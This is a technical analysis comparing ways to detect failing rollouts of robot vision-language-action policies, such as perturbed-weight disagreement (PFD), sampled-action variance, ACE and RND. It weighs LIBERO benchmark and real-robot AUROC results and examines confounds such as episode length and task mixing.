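Lee and Har interpret the disagreement between copies as epistemic uncertainty. If this is right, the disagreement should be small where the training data determines what the policy does and large where it doesn't. We can check this exactly for a linear policy.

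Activation noise has a simple interpretation. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W and adds a bias b, then noise in the input gives

W(h + ε) + b = Wh + (b + Wε)

Adding noise to a layer's activations gives the original layer with a randomly shifted bias. The shift is the same for every observation, so the noise does not change how the layer responds to differences between observations. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, use this relationship to perturb a language model's biases with little computation, by adding noise to its activations.

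Suppose the policy computes a single action number a = w·h, the sum of each activation times its weight. Adding noise with variance σ² to each activation gives the action a variance of σ²‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This variance doesn't depend on the observation, so the score is the same for every scene. Adding the noise to each weight instead gives the action a variance of σ²‖h‖², which depends on the observation only through the size of its activations.

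A Bayesian treatment of the same policy gives a different answer. Assume a standard normal prior for each weight and noise with variance 1 in the demonstrations. After n training examples with h pointing in some direction, the remaining variance of the weight in that direction is 1/(1 + n). Suppose training included the activations (1, 0) 100 times and (0, 1) once, and ended with weights of (2, 1). With σ = 0.1, the variances are:

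| Activations h | Training examples in this direction | Bayesian epistemic variance | Activation noise | Weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| (3, 0) | 100 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The Bayesian variance is about 50 times higher for (0, 1) than for (1, 0), because training hardly covered the direction of (0, 1). Neither kind of noise distinguishes the two. Weight noise also gives (3, 0) the highest uncertainty because its activations are larger, even though training covered its direction. The low-rank matrices in PFD behave the same way on average, since A and B have no preferred direction.

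No choice of σ would solve this problem. The posterior is narrow in directions that the data constrain and wide in the others, while noise of equal size in all directions contains no information about the training data. Liu and colleagues justify a narrow perturbation by the large amount of data used to train a language model, but they also use the same strength for every parameter they perturb. Even approximating the posterior would require knowing how quickly the training loss rises in each direction around the trained weights, and that requires training data or a summary of them.

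Monte Carlo dropout has a related weakness, even though its thinned networks are trained on the data. At a fixed dropout rate, a unit is as likely to be dropped after a million training examples as after ten. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) notes, citing earlier work, that the method's uncertainty need not converge unless the dropout rate is optimised too. Hung and colleagues learned the rate during training.

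Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested Monte Carlo dropout in small networks against a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network. Each method fitted a curve to 15, 50 or 150 points, with a gap in the middle of the data. The uncertainty of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network rose in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the spread from dropout stayed roughly constant. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, the dropout network made large errors inside the hole, but its variance was no higher there than elsewhere. Dropout had done better in Gal and Ghahramani's CO₂ example, so its behaviour seems to depend on the details of the network. Djupskås and colleagues advise against interpreting dropout variance as epistemic uncertainty without checking it empirically.

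### What changes in a deep network

A VLA is not linear, so its scores are not constant in the way the table suggests. For a small perturbation at one layer, activation noise gives an action number a variance of about

σ² × ‖g‖²

where g is the gradient, which gives the change in the action per unit change in each activation. In the linear policy, g is always w. In a deep network, g depends on the observation, because the later layers respond differently in different situations. The first version of Lee and Har's score can therefore vary from scene to scene, but what it measures is sensitivity. The revised score depends both on the sensitivity to the layer's output and on the size of the activations that the perturbed matrix multiplies.

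Because the score measures sensitivity, it can overestimate or underestimate a policy's missing knowledge. For example, a policy might pass an obstacle on the left when the obstacle is right of centre, and on the right when it is left of centre. Near the centre, a tiny change in the encoding flips the action, so the score is high even after thousands of demonstrations with centred obstacles. On an unfamiliar scene, the score may be low because the policy repeats a memorised motion that small changes do not affect.

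Activation size would be a useful control for PFD because it can be measured in a single run without perturbation. If it ranked failures nearly as well as PFD, there would be little reason to attribute PFD's results to disagreement between plausible models. Lee and Har's baselines include neither this control nor a direct measurement of the gradient.

The shared starting noise is another problem, and averaging the score over many noise draws would not solve it. In the earlier example with two parameter settings, the epistemic variance was 2.25, but a noise draw that led to −2 and +5 cm gave a score of 12.25. If changing the setting reverses which noise leads to which option, the other draw gives +2 and +1 cm, for a score of 0.25. The average score is then 6.25, which is 4 above the epistemic variance entirely because of the reversal.

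Averaged over starting noise, the perturbation score is at least as large as the variance of the copies' mean actions, and the gap grows as the perturbation has more effect on how noise maps to actions. A policy that has learned two good grips could therefore get a high score because its copies produce different ones. To estimate the means properly, an engineer would have to run each copy from several noise draws and average its actions before comparing the copies. With five copies and five draws each, this takes 25 runs of the action head per call.

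### Training may shape sensitivity

Lee and Har would reply that the trained network carries information about the data, even if the random matrices do not. They argue that nearby models should predict similar actions for an observation when training constrains the policy's behaviour there, and may disagree when it does not. In terms of the gradient, training would have made the policy insensitive to perturbation on familiar observations and left it sensitive on unfamiliar ones. The linear policy shows that this is not guaranteed, but a deep network has enough freedom for it to happen.

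The most detailed evidence comes from Mi and colleagues. They measured how well the spread under perturbation correlates with the actual error in networks that had no perturbation during training. These are the correlations between average spread and average error per image, for eight runs with the best setting they found:

| Network | Gaussian noise after training | Dropout after training | Monte Carlo dropout |
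|---|---|---|---|
| Depth estimation | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Image sharpening, SRGAN | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Image sharpening, SRresnet | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

In the first two rows, perturbing a finished network clearly gives useful information about its errors. The poor result for Monte Carlo dropout in depth estimation is weak evidence against the method, because that network had only one dropout layer, near its output. The last row, however, suggests that Gaussian noise may not transfer even between similar networks. SRGAN and SRresnet do the same task and differ in how they were trained, but the noise works well on one and fails on the other. The image-sharpening test used only the 14 pictures in the Set14 benchmark, so the per-image correlations are imprecise. For individual pixels, the correlation between spread and error under Gaussian noise was only 0.29 in depth estimation, 0.25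 for SRGAN and 0.17 for SRresnet.

Mi and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. If Z is the perturbed prediction, Y is the true value and C is the error of the average perturbed prediction, then for any t above C

P(|Z − Y| ≥ t) ≤ Var(Z) / (t − C)²

A small variance therefore makes large errors unlikely if C is also small. But C is itself an error of the kind the score is supposed to detect. With a variance of 0.01 and C = 0, the probability of an error of 0.5 or more is at most 4%. If C is 5 instead, the formula allows an error of nearly 5 every time, so it can't rule out a large mistake that all the policy's copies share.

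It is also unclear whether this evidence concerns epistemic uncertainty. Mi and colleagues report high variance in image regions with fine, random detail. A blurred patch of grass fits many sharp versions, and more training pictures would not reveal which one is correct, so at least part of what their method detects is closer to aleatoric uncertainty. In one test of whether the uncertainty is reducible, they chose additional training examples with high variance. The average error fell from 11.6 to 11.5, whereas random examples raised it to 12.3. This suggests that some of the uncertainty is reducible, but the improvement over the original network is tiny.

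Work on language models and vision-language models supports a link between sensitivity to perturbation and mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that wrong answers to arithmetic questions varied more under activation noise than right answers, even with sampling switched off. They relate this to earlier findings that inputs from unfamiliar classes often lie near decision boundaries, where a small disturbance can change the output. In *On Epistemic Uncertainty of Visual Tokens for Object Hallucinations*, Seo, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied models that describe images. They report that parts of an image whose encoding changes a lot under small adversarial perturbations have high epistemic uncertainty, and that this uncertainty is associated with descriptions of objects that are not there. Adversarial perturbations are chosen to cause as much change as possible, so the result does not transfer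 directly to random perturbations.

Together, these studies make it plausible that a sensitive policy is more likely to fail. They do not establish that sensitivity measures missing knowledge, and Djupskås and colleagues' results count against assuming that it does. A more direct test for a robot would be to add demonstrations of a shifted scene, retrain the policy and check whether the perturbation score falls on that scene. A fall would be convincing only if it exceeded any fall in the sampling score after the same retraining.

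### Choosing the perturbation strength

PFD requires a choice of perturbation strength, σ, whereas the sampling score for π0.5 has no such setting because its starting noise comes from the same distribution as in training. If the perturbation is too strong, the copies produce poor actions even in familiar scenes, and their disagreement no longer separates failures from successes. If it is very weak, the scores become tiny, but their order may still be informative until rounding errors distort it.

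In simulation, Lee and Har chose σ on LIBERO-10 without added shifts, using the original policy and one perturbed copy. For π0.5, the AUROC peaked at 0.892 with σ = 0.6 and was stable between 0.5 and 0.6. For OpenVLA-OFT, it peaked at 0.958 with σ = 0.05 and was stable between 0.01 and 0.1. The best σ for π0.5 was 12 times the best σ for OpenVLA-OFT, but Lee and Har perturbed a different part of each policy, so these results don't show whether the policy or the perturbed part explains the difference.

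The value did not carry over to the real robot either. Lee and Har fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 demonstrations of picking up a green cup and placing it in a box, and tried five strengths on 30 separate rollouts with the same cup:

| σ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.720 | 0.750 | 0.740 | 0.655 | 0.400 |

The new robot's detector used a perturbation strength of σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.3, half the strength that worked best in simulation, the score was worse than chance. Keeping σ = 0.6 for the new robot would probably have made the detector useless, with no sign of the problem until failures came in.

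These 30 rollouts comprised 20 successes and 10 failures, which form 200 success-failure pairs. AUROCs of 0.720 and 0.750 differ by only six pairs, so the exact choice among the three lowest values hardly matters. With so few failures, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.1. The value of 0.400 is therefore consistent with an uninformative score and does not show that the ranking reverses. The drop from 0.750 is harder to dismiss, because Lee and Har computed all five values on the same rollouts.

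The sweep also limits one of PFD's main advantages, because choosing σ this way requires labelled failures. Lee and Har call PFD training-free and contrast it with detectors that learn from labelled successes and failures, since failures can be costly and unsafe to collect. PFD trains nothing, and its alarm level comes from successful rollouts alone. But an AUROC cannot be computed without failures, so choosing σ on the real robot took ten labelled ones. The simulated sweep needed failures too, and because π0.5 succeeded in 95.4% of rollouts on LIBERO-10, only about one rollout in 22 supplies one. All of these failures came from familiar conditions, so Lee and Har did not tune σ on the shifted scenes they later used for testing. An engineer with a new robot would still need to collect some failures first or risk using a poor value of σ.

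Mi and colleagues found that the best perturbations hardly worsen the predictions, which suggests a way to choose σ without failures. An engineer could run the perturbed copies on successful rollouts and raise σ only until the copies' actions begin to diverge from the original policy's. Lee and Har did not test whether a σ chosen this way would come close to the best one in their sweeps.

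## Which signal separates failed from successful rollouts better under shift?

In every shifted suite Lee and Har tested, the perturbation score separated failed from successful rollouts better than the variance of sampled actions did. But the average gap was moderate, and ACE, which uses the same sampled actions as the variance, closed more than half of it in simulation.

Both versions of the paper test π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, using five action chunks per call for each score and 500 rollouts per suite, spread over ten tasks. Each AUROC compares failed and successful rollouts from one suite, all under the same kind of shift. A score that reacted only to the unfamiliar scene would rise equally in both groups and have an AUROC near 0.5, so a high AUROC requires the score to rise more in failed rollouts.

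### Perturbed copies against sampled variance

The first version perturbs the activations and covers eight suites. The perturbation score had a higher AUROC than sampling in all eight, averaging about 0.858 against 0.791. On the Goal suite with changed surroundings, perturbation had an AUROC of 0.865 against 0.736 for sampling, so it put 13.5% of failure-success pairs in the wrong order instead of 26.4%. On the Object suite with moved objects, perturbation reached 0.651, while sampling was slightly worse than chance at 0.482.

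The revision perturbs the weights and covers twelve suites. PFD beat sampled variance in all of them, by 0.866 to 0.814 on average, so it puts about 13% of pairs in the wrong order and sampling about 19%. The results vary a lot even within one type of shift. The table gives three of the four position suites, with averages for the remaining nine worked out from the overall figures:

| Suite | Sampled variance | ACE | PFD |
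|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, position shift | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.961 |
| Object, position shift | 0.484 | 0.428 | 0.640 |
| Goal, position shift | 0.848 | 0.885 | 0.891 |
| Average of the other nine | about 0.833 | about 0.885 | about 0.878 |
| Average of all twelve | 0.814 | 0.843 | 0.866 |

On the Spatial suite, π0.5 fails in more than half of rollouts, and the spread of five samples from the unchanged policy identifies those failures almost as well as PFD does. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that sampling only picks up harmless variety. It fits better with the behaviour of the toy flow policies discussed earlier.

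Perturbation helps most on the Object suite, though every method performs poorly there. PFD leads sampling by 0.156, three times its average lead, but still misorders more than a third of the pairs. The runner-up, at 0.604, is random network distillation (RND), the two-network check for unfamiliar inputs that FIPER also uses. Lee and Har apply it to the policy's encoding of the action chunk, and it does not measure disagreement between actions. RND also scored slightly higher than sampled variance on Goal, 0.859 to 0.848.

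PFD beats sampling on all twelve suites, which would be very unlikely if the two scores were equally good and the suites were independent tests. The suites are not fully independent, since they share one policy, many of the same scenes and one perturbation strength, which Lee and Har had tuned on labelled failures. Still, it would be odd for these shared factors to put PFD ahead on every suite. Its lead is smaller on the four suites that only the revision covers, where PFD averages about 0.92 and sampling about 0.88.

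Both scores use five chunks, the same variance formula and the same moving average, so the statistic cannot explain the gap. But PFD varies weights in the backbone, while sampling varies noise in the action head. PFD's advantage might therefore come from perturbing the weights or from changing how the policy encodes the scene. Adding a small random change to the encoding that the backbone passes to the action head, with all weights fixed, would help distinguish these explanations.

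### The same samples with a different statistic

ACE has an average AUROC of 0.843 and beats PFD in six of the twelve suites, although by Lee and Har's reasoning it should have the same blind spots as the sampling score. Both scores use the same five chunks, so by that reasoning they should measure the same aleatoric uncertainty.

PFD beats ACE on all three position suites in the table. ACE's six wins come from the other nine suites, where it is also slightly ahead on average. PFD's overall lead depends heavily on the Object suite with moved objects. Without that suite, the averages are about 0.887 for PFD and 0.880 for ACE, and the lead shrinks from 0.023 to less than 0.01. The suite still belongs in the comparison, because the policy fails in 79% of its rollouts and an operator would want a warning about that. But the two overall averages alone would wrongly suggest that PFD has a steady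 advantage.

The tests fill three of the four cells in a simple grid of average AUROCs:

| Source of the five chunks | Variance of all seven action numbers | Entropy of gripper positions |
|---|---|---|
| One policy, different noise | 0.814 | 0.843 |
| Perturbed copies, same noise | 0.866 | Not among the methods compared |

The statistic computed from the chunks matters about as much as the source of randomness. In the first column, switching from sampling to perturbation adds 0.052. In the top row, switching from variance to entropy adds 0.029 without changing the policy. On single suites, the statistic can matter more than the source. On the Spatial suite with moved objects, switching from variance to entropy lowers the score by 0.106, about six times the gain from switching from sampling to perturbation.

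The missing result for perturbation combined with entropy limits what can be concluded about either method. If entropy improved the perturbation score as much as it improves the sampling score, the combination would reach about 0.895, and the case for perturbation would be stronger than PFD's results suggest. But entropy might add nothing to the perturbation score, for example because perturbed copies drift apart gradually and rarely split into distinct groups. If the perturbed chunks were saved, this can be tested without more rollouts.

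It is also unclear which part of ACE helps. Besides replacing variance with entropy, ACE leaves out the gripper's orientation and its opening and closing, which can dominate the variance. It is also computed from the gripper's path, whereas the variance treats each movement command separately. Suppose the commands in two sampled chunks differ by half a centimetre sideways at each of ten steps. If the difference is always in the same direction, the paths end 5 cm apart and one may miss the bowl, but if it alternates between left and right, they are never more than half a centimetre apart. The variance of the commands is the same in both cases. Computing the variance of the positions alone would show how much of ACE's gain comes from measuring entropy over cells and how much from using positions instead of full commands.

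A result against sampled variance is only weak evidence against sampling scores in general, because there are many kinds. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a study of runtime monitoring, groups four of them together: the entropy of clusters of sampled actions, a score based on the spread of the samples' covariance matrix, STAC and ACE.

### Other evidence that the statistic matters

Two further studies hold the source of disagreement fixed and change the statistic, though neither uses the sampling score as a baseline.

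In *Coherent Moment Propagation*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) fit a Laplace approximation to the last layer of π0.5's action head. This is a Gaussian distribution over the weights, centred on the trained values, that is narrow in directions where the training loss rises steeply and wide where it is flat. It is a more principled way to generate plausible weights than PFD's random matrices of fixed size, which don't use the training data, but it requires a pass over 30,000 observations.

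They tested failure detection on nine LIBERO tasks that the policy had not trained on, chosen because it succeeded in 30% to 70% of attempts, with 50 rollouts per task. Each method below turns the same uncertainty about the last layer into a score. The second column repeats the test after they widened the layer's input with the backbone's encoding of the images and instruction, which leaves the policy's actions unchanged. The figures are balanced accuracies, so they are not comparable with the AUROCs above:

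| What the method computes | Original last layer | Widened last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between predicted velocities at one point on the path (DECU) | 0.591 | 0.605 |
| Variance carried through the flow steps, forgetting which weights caused it (BayesDiff) | 0.633 | 0.664 |
| Disagreement between velocity fields along the path (VFD) | 0.757 | 0.613 |
| Entropy of the final chunks (GU) | 0.770 | 0.741 |
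| Variance carried through the flow steps, keeping track of the weights (CoMP-UKF) | 0.783 | 0.794 |

In the first column, accuracy ranges from 0.591 to 0.783, even though the uncertain weights are the same throughout. GU is the most similar to PFD because it samples several settings of the weights and compares the finished action chunks. It does far better than DECU, which samples from the same distribution but compares velocities at a single point.

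The two methods that carry variance through the flow steps show how a statistic can be wrong even with the right weights. Suppose weight uncertainty shifts the action sideways at each of ten flow steps, with a standard deviation of 0.1 cm per step. The same weights are used at every step, so if the shifts line up, their total has a standard deviation of 1 cm and a variance of 1 cm². BayesDiff in effect treats the shifts as independent, which gives a variance of only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 cm², and this figure keeps shrinking as the flow is divided into more steps. A uniformly smaller score would still rank rollouts correctly, but in a separate test on simulated tasks, Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues found that BayesDiff also reorders the observations. It placed at most 40% of the most and least uncertain observations correctly, compared with 77% to 93% for their own method.

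In the second column, widening the layer helps CoMP-UKF slightly but lowers VFD from 0.757 to 0.613, close to the lowest score. A statistic that suits one set of disturbed weights can be a poor choice for another, so the effects of source and statistic shouldn't be treated as independent and added together. The guess of 0.895 for the empty cell above calls for the same caution. Because all of these methods disturb only the last layer of the head, the results also make it less likely that a perturbation has to reach the backbone to be useful.

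Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compare statistics on pairs of separately fine-tuned policies. The paper shares its first author with FIPER. Its proposed score, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), follows a chunk from noise to action under one policy. At each step it asks both policies for a velocity at the same point and computes

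s / (1 − s) × (distance between the two velocities)²

where s runs from 0 (pure noise) towards 1 (finished action). With ten steps, the weight s / (1 − s) rises from 0 at the first step to 9 at the last, so disagreement about the final shape of the action counts most. The score is the average over steps and over several starting noises. Under idealised assumptions, this quantity equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies' action distributions, a standard measure of how different two distributions are.

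For ten long LIBERO tasks, they measured how closely each score at the start of an attempt followed the policy's success rate on the task. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that more uncertain tasks always have lower success:

| Policy | ACE | Distance between the two policies' actions | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| X-VLA | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| FastWAM | −0.29 | −0.12 | 0.44 |

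The last two columns use the same pairs of policies, and changing the statistic adds at least 0.2 each time. This is probably partly because the action distance starts each policy from its own noise, so it includes the ordinary spread of samples as well as any real difference between the policies. A third score, which starts both policies from the same noise and computes the entropy of the results, came second to VFD. This supports PFD's choice to fix the noise, although the third score also uses a different formula. The table ranks tasks by difficulty, not single rollouts by outcome, so it cannot establish which signal works better for a runtime monitor.

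ACE ranks last in all three rows, performing worse than it did on LIBERO-PRO. Here it scores only the first observation of each attempt, so it cannot detect a problem as it develops.

### Activation noise against weight perturbation

Lee and Har changed their perturbation between versions, which invites the question of whether the new one is better. Eight suites appear in both:

| Run | Sampling | Perturbation | Gap |
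|---|---|---|---|
| First version, activation noise | about 0.791 | about 0.858 | 0.067 |
| Revision, PFD | about 0.780 | about 0.840 | 0.060 |

Activation noise has the higher average, but the two figures come from separate runs. The sampling score, which uses no perturbation, was also 0.011 higher in the first run. Relative to each run's sampling score, activation noise leads PFD by only 0.007. That difference is too small to rank them, and it doesn't show that the revision improved detection. A fair test would compute both scores on the same rollouts and tune the strength of each perturbation in the same way.

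Activation noise amounts to a random shift of each layer's bias, so there is less reason to think it represents an alternative model that the training data would also support. If perturbation worked because it resembled sampling from a posterior, PFD should have clearly outperformed activation noise, but the two nearly tied. Both methods measure the policy's sensitivity to disturbance, and that may be all the ranking requires.

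On the Object suite with moved objects, the two runs gave similar results. Sampling scored 0.482 and 0.484, while activation noise scored 0.651 and PFD 0.640. So sampling's weakness on that suite, and the finding that the other methods partly remedy it, are not specific to one set of rollouts, though both runs came from the same laboratory and used the same policy.

### A change of cup on a real robot

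For their test on hardware, Lee and Har replaced the green cup from the fine-tuning demonstrations with a black one. They recorded 30 successes and 20 failures, which makes 600 failure-success pairs:

| Score | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 0.948 | about 31 |
| PFD | 0.862 | about 83 |
| Sampled variance | 0.803 | about 118 |
| ACE | 0.716 | about 170 |

PFD again beats sampled variance, this time by 0.059. With 20 failures, that margin would prove little on its own, but it is about the same as the margin in simulation.

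Of the two scores computed from sampled chunks, ACE was better in simulation, but the variance was better by 0.087 on the robot. The claim that ACE nearly matches PFD therefore relies on the simulation results. ACE may have done worse on the robot because five samples are too few for a binned entropy on a new arm with longer chunks, but Lee and Har's results don't allow a check of that explanation.

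RND scores best on the robot, although it does not compare actions. The black cup does not explain its lead, because the cup was just as black in the successful rollouts. In a single pick-and-place task, the encodings of successful action chunks are probably all similar, so any departure from them suggests a failure. Each simulated suite has ten tasks, and its reference set holds only five successful rollouts per task, so the detector must cover more varied successes with few examples of each. That could explain why RND led on the robot but trailed PFD in all three position suites above. The encoding may also depart only after the grasp has failed, in which case the high AUROC would be of little use as a warning.

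For a robot that repeats one task, a small novelty detector trained on successes may well work better than either kind of uncertainty. The only shift tested was a cup of a different colour, with no change of position, which is too narrow to show how far this result extends.

### Tests by other groups

Nobody outside Lee and Har's laboratory seems to have published a test of PFD, or of their activation noise, against sampling on the same rollouts. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, cite the activation-noise method among earlier work on failure detection, but compare their own scores with pairs of trained policies. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues test several ways of varying weights in the same π0.5 policy family on LIBERO, but their baselines include neither sampled actions nor PFD.

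Römer and colleagues provide the closest thing to an outside check. They tested a real robot arm on placing a bowl on a plate, stacking bowls and putting a brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit or a pan added to the background. To use less compute than fine-tuning a second policy would take, they made one by adding Gaussian noise to the first policy's weights, scaled to each layer. Scored with VFD, this perturbed copy reached a balanced accuracy of 0.68. STAC and ACE, the two monitors that rely on sampling alone, scored 14 to 25 percentage points lower, between about 0.43 and 0.54, which is roughly chance level.

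This result supports perturbation with evidence from a different laboratory and different tasks. ACE also performed poorly on hardware again. But the experiment changes both the source and the statistic, because VFD needs two networks and cannot be computed from samples of a single policy. The statistic alone can change the results considerably, so not all of the 14 to 25 points can be attributed to the perturbation. Römer and colleagues also did not include the plain variance of sampled actions, which did better than ACE on Lee and Har's robot.

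A narrower comparison in the same experiment is cleaner because it uses the same statistic and rollouts for both policies. With one noise sample and a single evaluation of the velocity field, a separately fine-tuned second policy reached 0.70, while the copy with randomly perturbed weights reached 0.68. The small gap makes it more plausible that a crude perturbation can produce useful disagreement.

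The AUROCs above do not establish that the disagreement is epistemic. Keller and colleagues point to earlier findings that the spread between different settings of a network's weights can follow noise in the data more closely than the amount of data. They also note that an aleatoric estimate can track unfamiliarity by accident. Either effect could produce these AUROCs. This matters less when choosing a monitor, since a ranking is useful whatever causes it, but it is a reason not to expect the order of the two scores to hold for every policy and kind of shift.

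## Could episode length, task mix or small samples explain the scores?

A high AUROC may not come from the policy's uncertainty. Failed rollouts last longer than successful ones, each suite mixes ten tasks that may differ in difficulty, and some suites contain only a handful of failures. Each of these can shift an AUROC by more than 0.052, PFD's average lead over sampled variance in Lee and Har's revision. An effect that favours one of the two scores is a more serious worry than one that raises both equally, which would make both look too good without changing which is better.

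### Failed rollouts run longer

A successful rollout ends as soon as the task is done, while a failing one usually continues until time runs out. In tests of π0.5 on the ordinary LIBERO suites, *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* reports that successful rollouts averaged 15.5 chunks and that every failed one ran to the limit of 28, 30 or 52 chunks, depending on the suite. Other policies and benchmarks show the same pattern. Across eight policy-benchmark combinations, between 26% and 55% of failed rollouts ran longer than the longest of 50 successful ones.

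The rollout score is a maximum, so each extra call is another chance at a high value. Suppose the call scores are pure noise, drawn independently from the same distribution in every rollout. Put the scores of one failed and one successful rollout into a single list. The highest score is equally likely to sit anywhere in the list, so the failed rollout wins with probability

AUROC = n_fail / (n_fail + n_success)

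where n_fail and n_success are the numbers of calls in the two rollouts. With 52 and 15 calls, this gives 0.78. A score with no information at all would come close to sampling's average of 0.814.

That example exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the average of 15.5 covers all four suites, while the limit of 52 applies only to the long tasks of LIBERO-10. If successes took about 11 chunks in each of the three shorter suites, and all suites contributed equally, successes in LIBERO-10 would take about 29. Noise would then reach 0.72 with a limit of 28 chunks and 0.64 with a limit of 52. Lee and Har's moving average over five calls changes these figures a little, since neighbouring averages share most of their values. If each rollout instead had one constant score, its length would make no difference.

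Some of Lee and Har's results show that episode length cannot be the dominant effect everywhere. On LIBERO-10 with changed objects, the distance-based unfamiliarity score fell well below chance, even though it is also taken as a maximum over the episode. But that score may fluctuate less from call to call than the action scores, so its low AUROC does not rule out a large effect of length on the action scores.

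### Sums, clocks and the early AUROC

Summing a score over the whole rollout makes the length effect much stronger. If every call has a score of 1, a successful rollout of 15 calls totals 15 and a failed one of 52 calls totals 52. The sum separates them perfectly, even though the scores contain no information about what the robot is doing.

Römer and colleagues tested the effect of episode length by comparing sums over the whole rollout with sums over a sliding window of recent calls, using the same type of constant alarm level for both. Summing over the whole rollout could raise accuracy, but the alarms came much later. It also did much better on tasks where successes and failures differ a lot in duration, and they conclude that it recognises failures mainly by their length. Their five tasks differ widely in how much longer than average a rollout can last. The average rollout lasted 8 of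 at most 22 steps when pushing a chair, but 31 of at most 38 in PushT.

Simply counting the calls so far would do even better. If all failures run to the limit and all successes stop before it, this count has an AUROC of 1. But it is useless as an early warning, because it can't raise an alarm without risking a false one until the attempt has lasted longer than any normal success. So a high AUROC over complete rollouts is not enough to justify computing five action chunks per call.

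There is a case for letting scores build up over time anyway, since a mild but persistent rise is real evidence of trouble. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM) for this:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − μ₀ − k)

Here zₜ is the score at call t, μ₀ is the typical score in successful rollouts and k is a safety margin. With μ₀ = 1 and k = 0.25, a steady score of 1 keeps the total at zero however long the rollout lasts, while a steady 1.5 brings it to 5 after 20 calls. Unlike a plain sum, the total doesn't grow just because a rollout is longer, but longer rollouts still have more chances to cross the alarm level through noise.

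Lee and Har's first version includes a partial check on length, an early AUROC that uses only the first 70% of the maximum episode length. These are the averages over its eight suites:

| Score | Complete rollout | First 70% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Activation noise | about 0.858 | about 0.785 |
| Sampling | about 0.791 | about 0.729 |
| Lead of activation noise | 0.067 | 0.056 |

Both scores fall by similar amounts and most of the lead remains, so the lead does not come from the last 30% of the time limit. The revision gives no early AUROC, so PFD can't be checked in the same way.

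The early AUROC removes only part of the length advantage. Seventy percent of 28 chunks is about 20, and many successes finish well before that. Under the durations assumed above, the AUROC of pure noise would fall from 0.72 to 0.64 in a suite with a limit of 28, and from 0.64 to 0.56 in LIBERO-10. The cut also discards real evidence, such as the arm moving erratically after it has dropped the bowl. The drop of 0.06 to 0.07 therefore reflects both the reduced length advantage and the lost evidence, and these averages are not enough to separate the two.

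Length could still favour one score, because the maximum over a longer rollout tends to rise more for a score that fluctuates more from call to call. Sampling draws new noise at every call, but PFD's matrices stay fixed for the whole rollout, so extra calls do not redraw them. If this difference matters, length probably helps sampling at least as much as PFD. Comparing how much each score fluctuates within successful rollouts would test that guess.

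### Ten tasks share one AUROC

Each of Lee and Har's suites pools 500 rollouts from ten tasks, so a score can do well just by recognising which tasks are hard. Suppose a suite has two tasks with 50 rollouts each, and the policy succeeds in 45 rollouts of the easy task and 5 of the hard one. A score is 1 throughout the hard task and 0 throughout the easy one. The 50 failures and 50 successes form 2,500 pairs:

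- In 2,025 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the order is right.
- In 25 pairs, it is the other way round and the order is wrong.
- In 450 pairs, both rollouts come from the same task and tie, which counts as half.

The AUROC is (2,025 + 225) / 2,500 = 0.90, even though the score does not separate failures from successes within either task. An operator could use such a score to decide which tasks to give the robot, but not to detect that a particular attempt is failing.

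Pooling tasks can also make a good detector score badly. Suppose another score ranks every failure above every success within each task, but all its values are higher in the easy task, perhaps because that task involves larger movements. It then correctly ranks only the 450 same-task pairs and the 25 pairs that combine a failure in the easy task with a success in the other, for an AUROC of 0.19. Something similar could contribute to sampling's AUROC of 0.484 on the Object suite with moved objects, for example if the policy repeats a smooth, memorised motion in the tasks it always fails. Lee and Har report neither success rates nor AUROCs for single tasks, so this is a guess.

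With ten tasks of equal size and equal success rate, 90% of pairs compare rollouts from different tasks. Unequal success rates raise that share. PFD's whole average lead of 0.052 could therefore come from ordering these cross-task pairs correctly about 6 percentage points more often than sampling does, with no advantage within any task.

Keller and colleagues measured how much task differences matter on LIBERO-10. They used SmolVLA, a small VLA with a flow-matching head, and trained it with three different random seeds. The training data covered three of the ten tasks, and further demonstrations arrived in rounds. They ran each policy three times from each of 50 starting positions per task. This let them divide the variance in outcomes into differences between tasks, repeatable differences between starting positions, and differences between runs from the same position:

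| Source of variance in outcomes | Before extra demonstrations | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Between tasks | 71–76% | 27–37% |
| Between starting positions of one task | 3–7% | 20–25% |
| Between runs from the same position | the rest | about 44% |

Before the extra demonstrations, the policies almost always failed on the seven tasks they had not been trained on and succeeded in 70% to 88% of runs on the other three. The number of demonstrations for each task predicted its success rate about as well as any uncertainty score did. Averaged over the two stages, the rank correlation was 0.82 for the number of demonstrations, 0.75 for VFD with two trained policies and 0.43 for ACE.

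The scores did far worse within tasks. After ten rounds, VFD had an average AUROC of 0.55 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.60), and the best score, a measure of distance from the training demonstrations, reached 0.61 (0.56 to 0.66). ACE and the other entropy-based scores were near or below chance.

These low figures do not mean that Lee and Har's scores are equally weak within tasks, because those scores follow the whole attempt. Keller and colleagues computed each score once, from the first camera images, before the arm moved, so it could not predict the 44% of variance that arises between runs from the same position.

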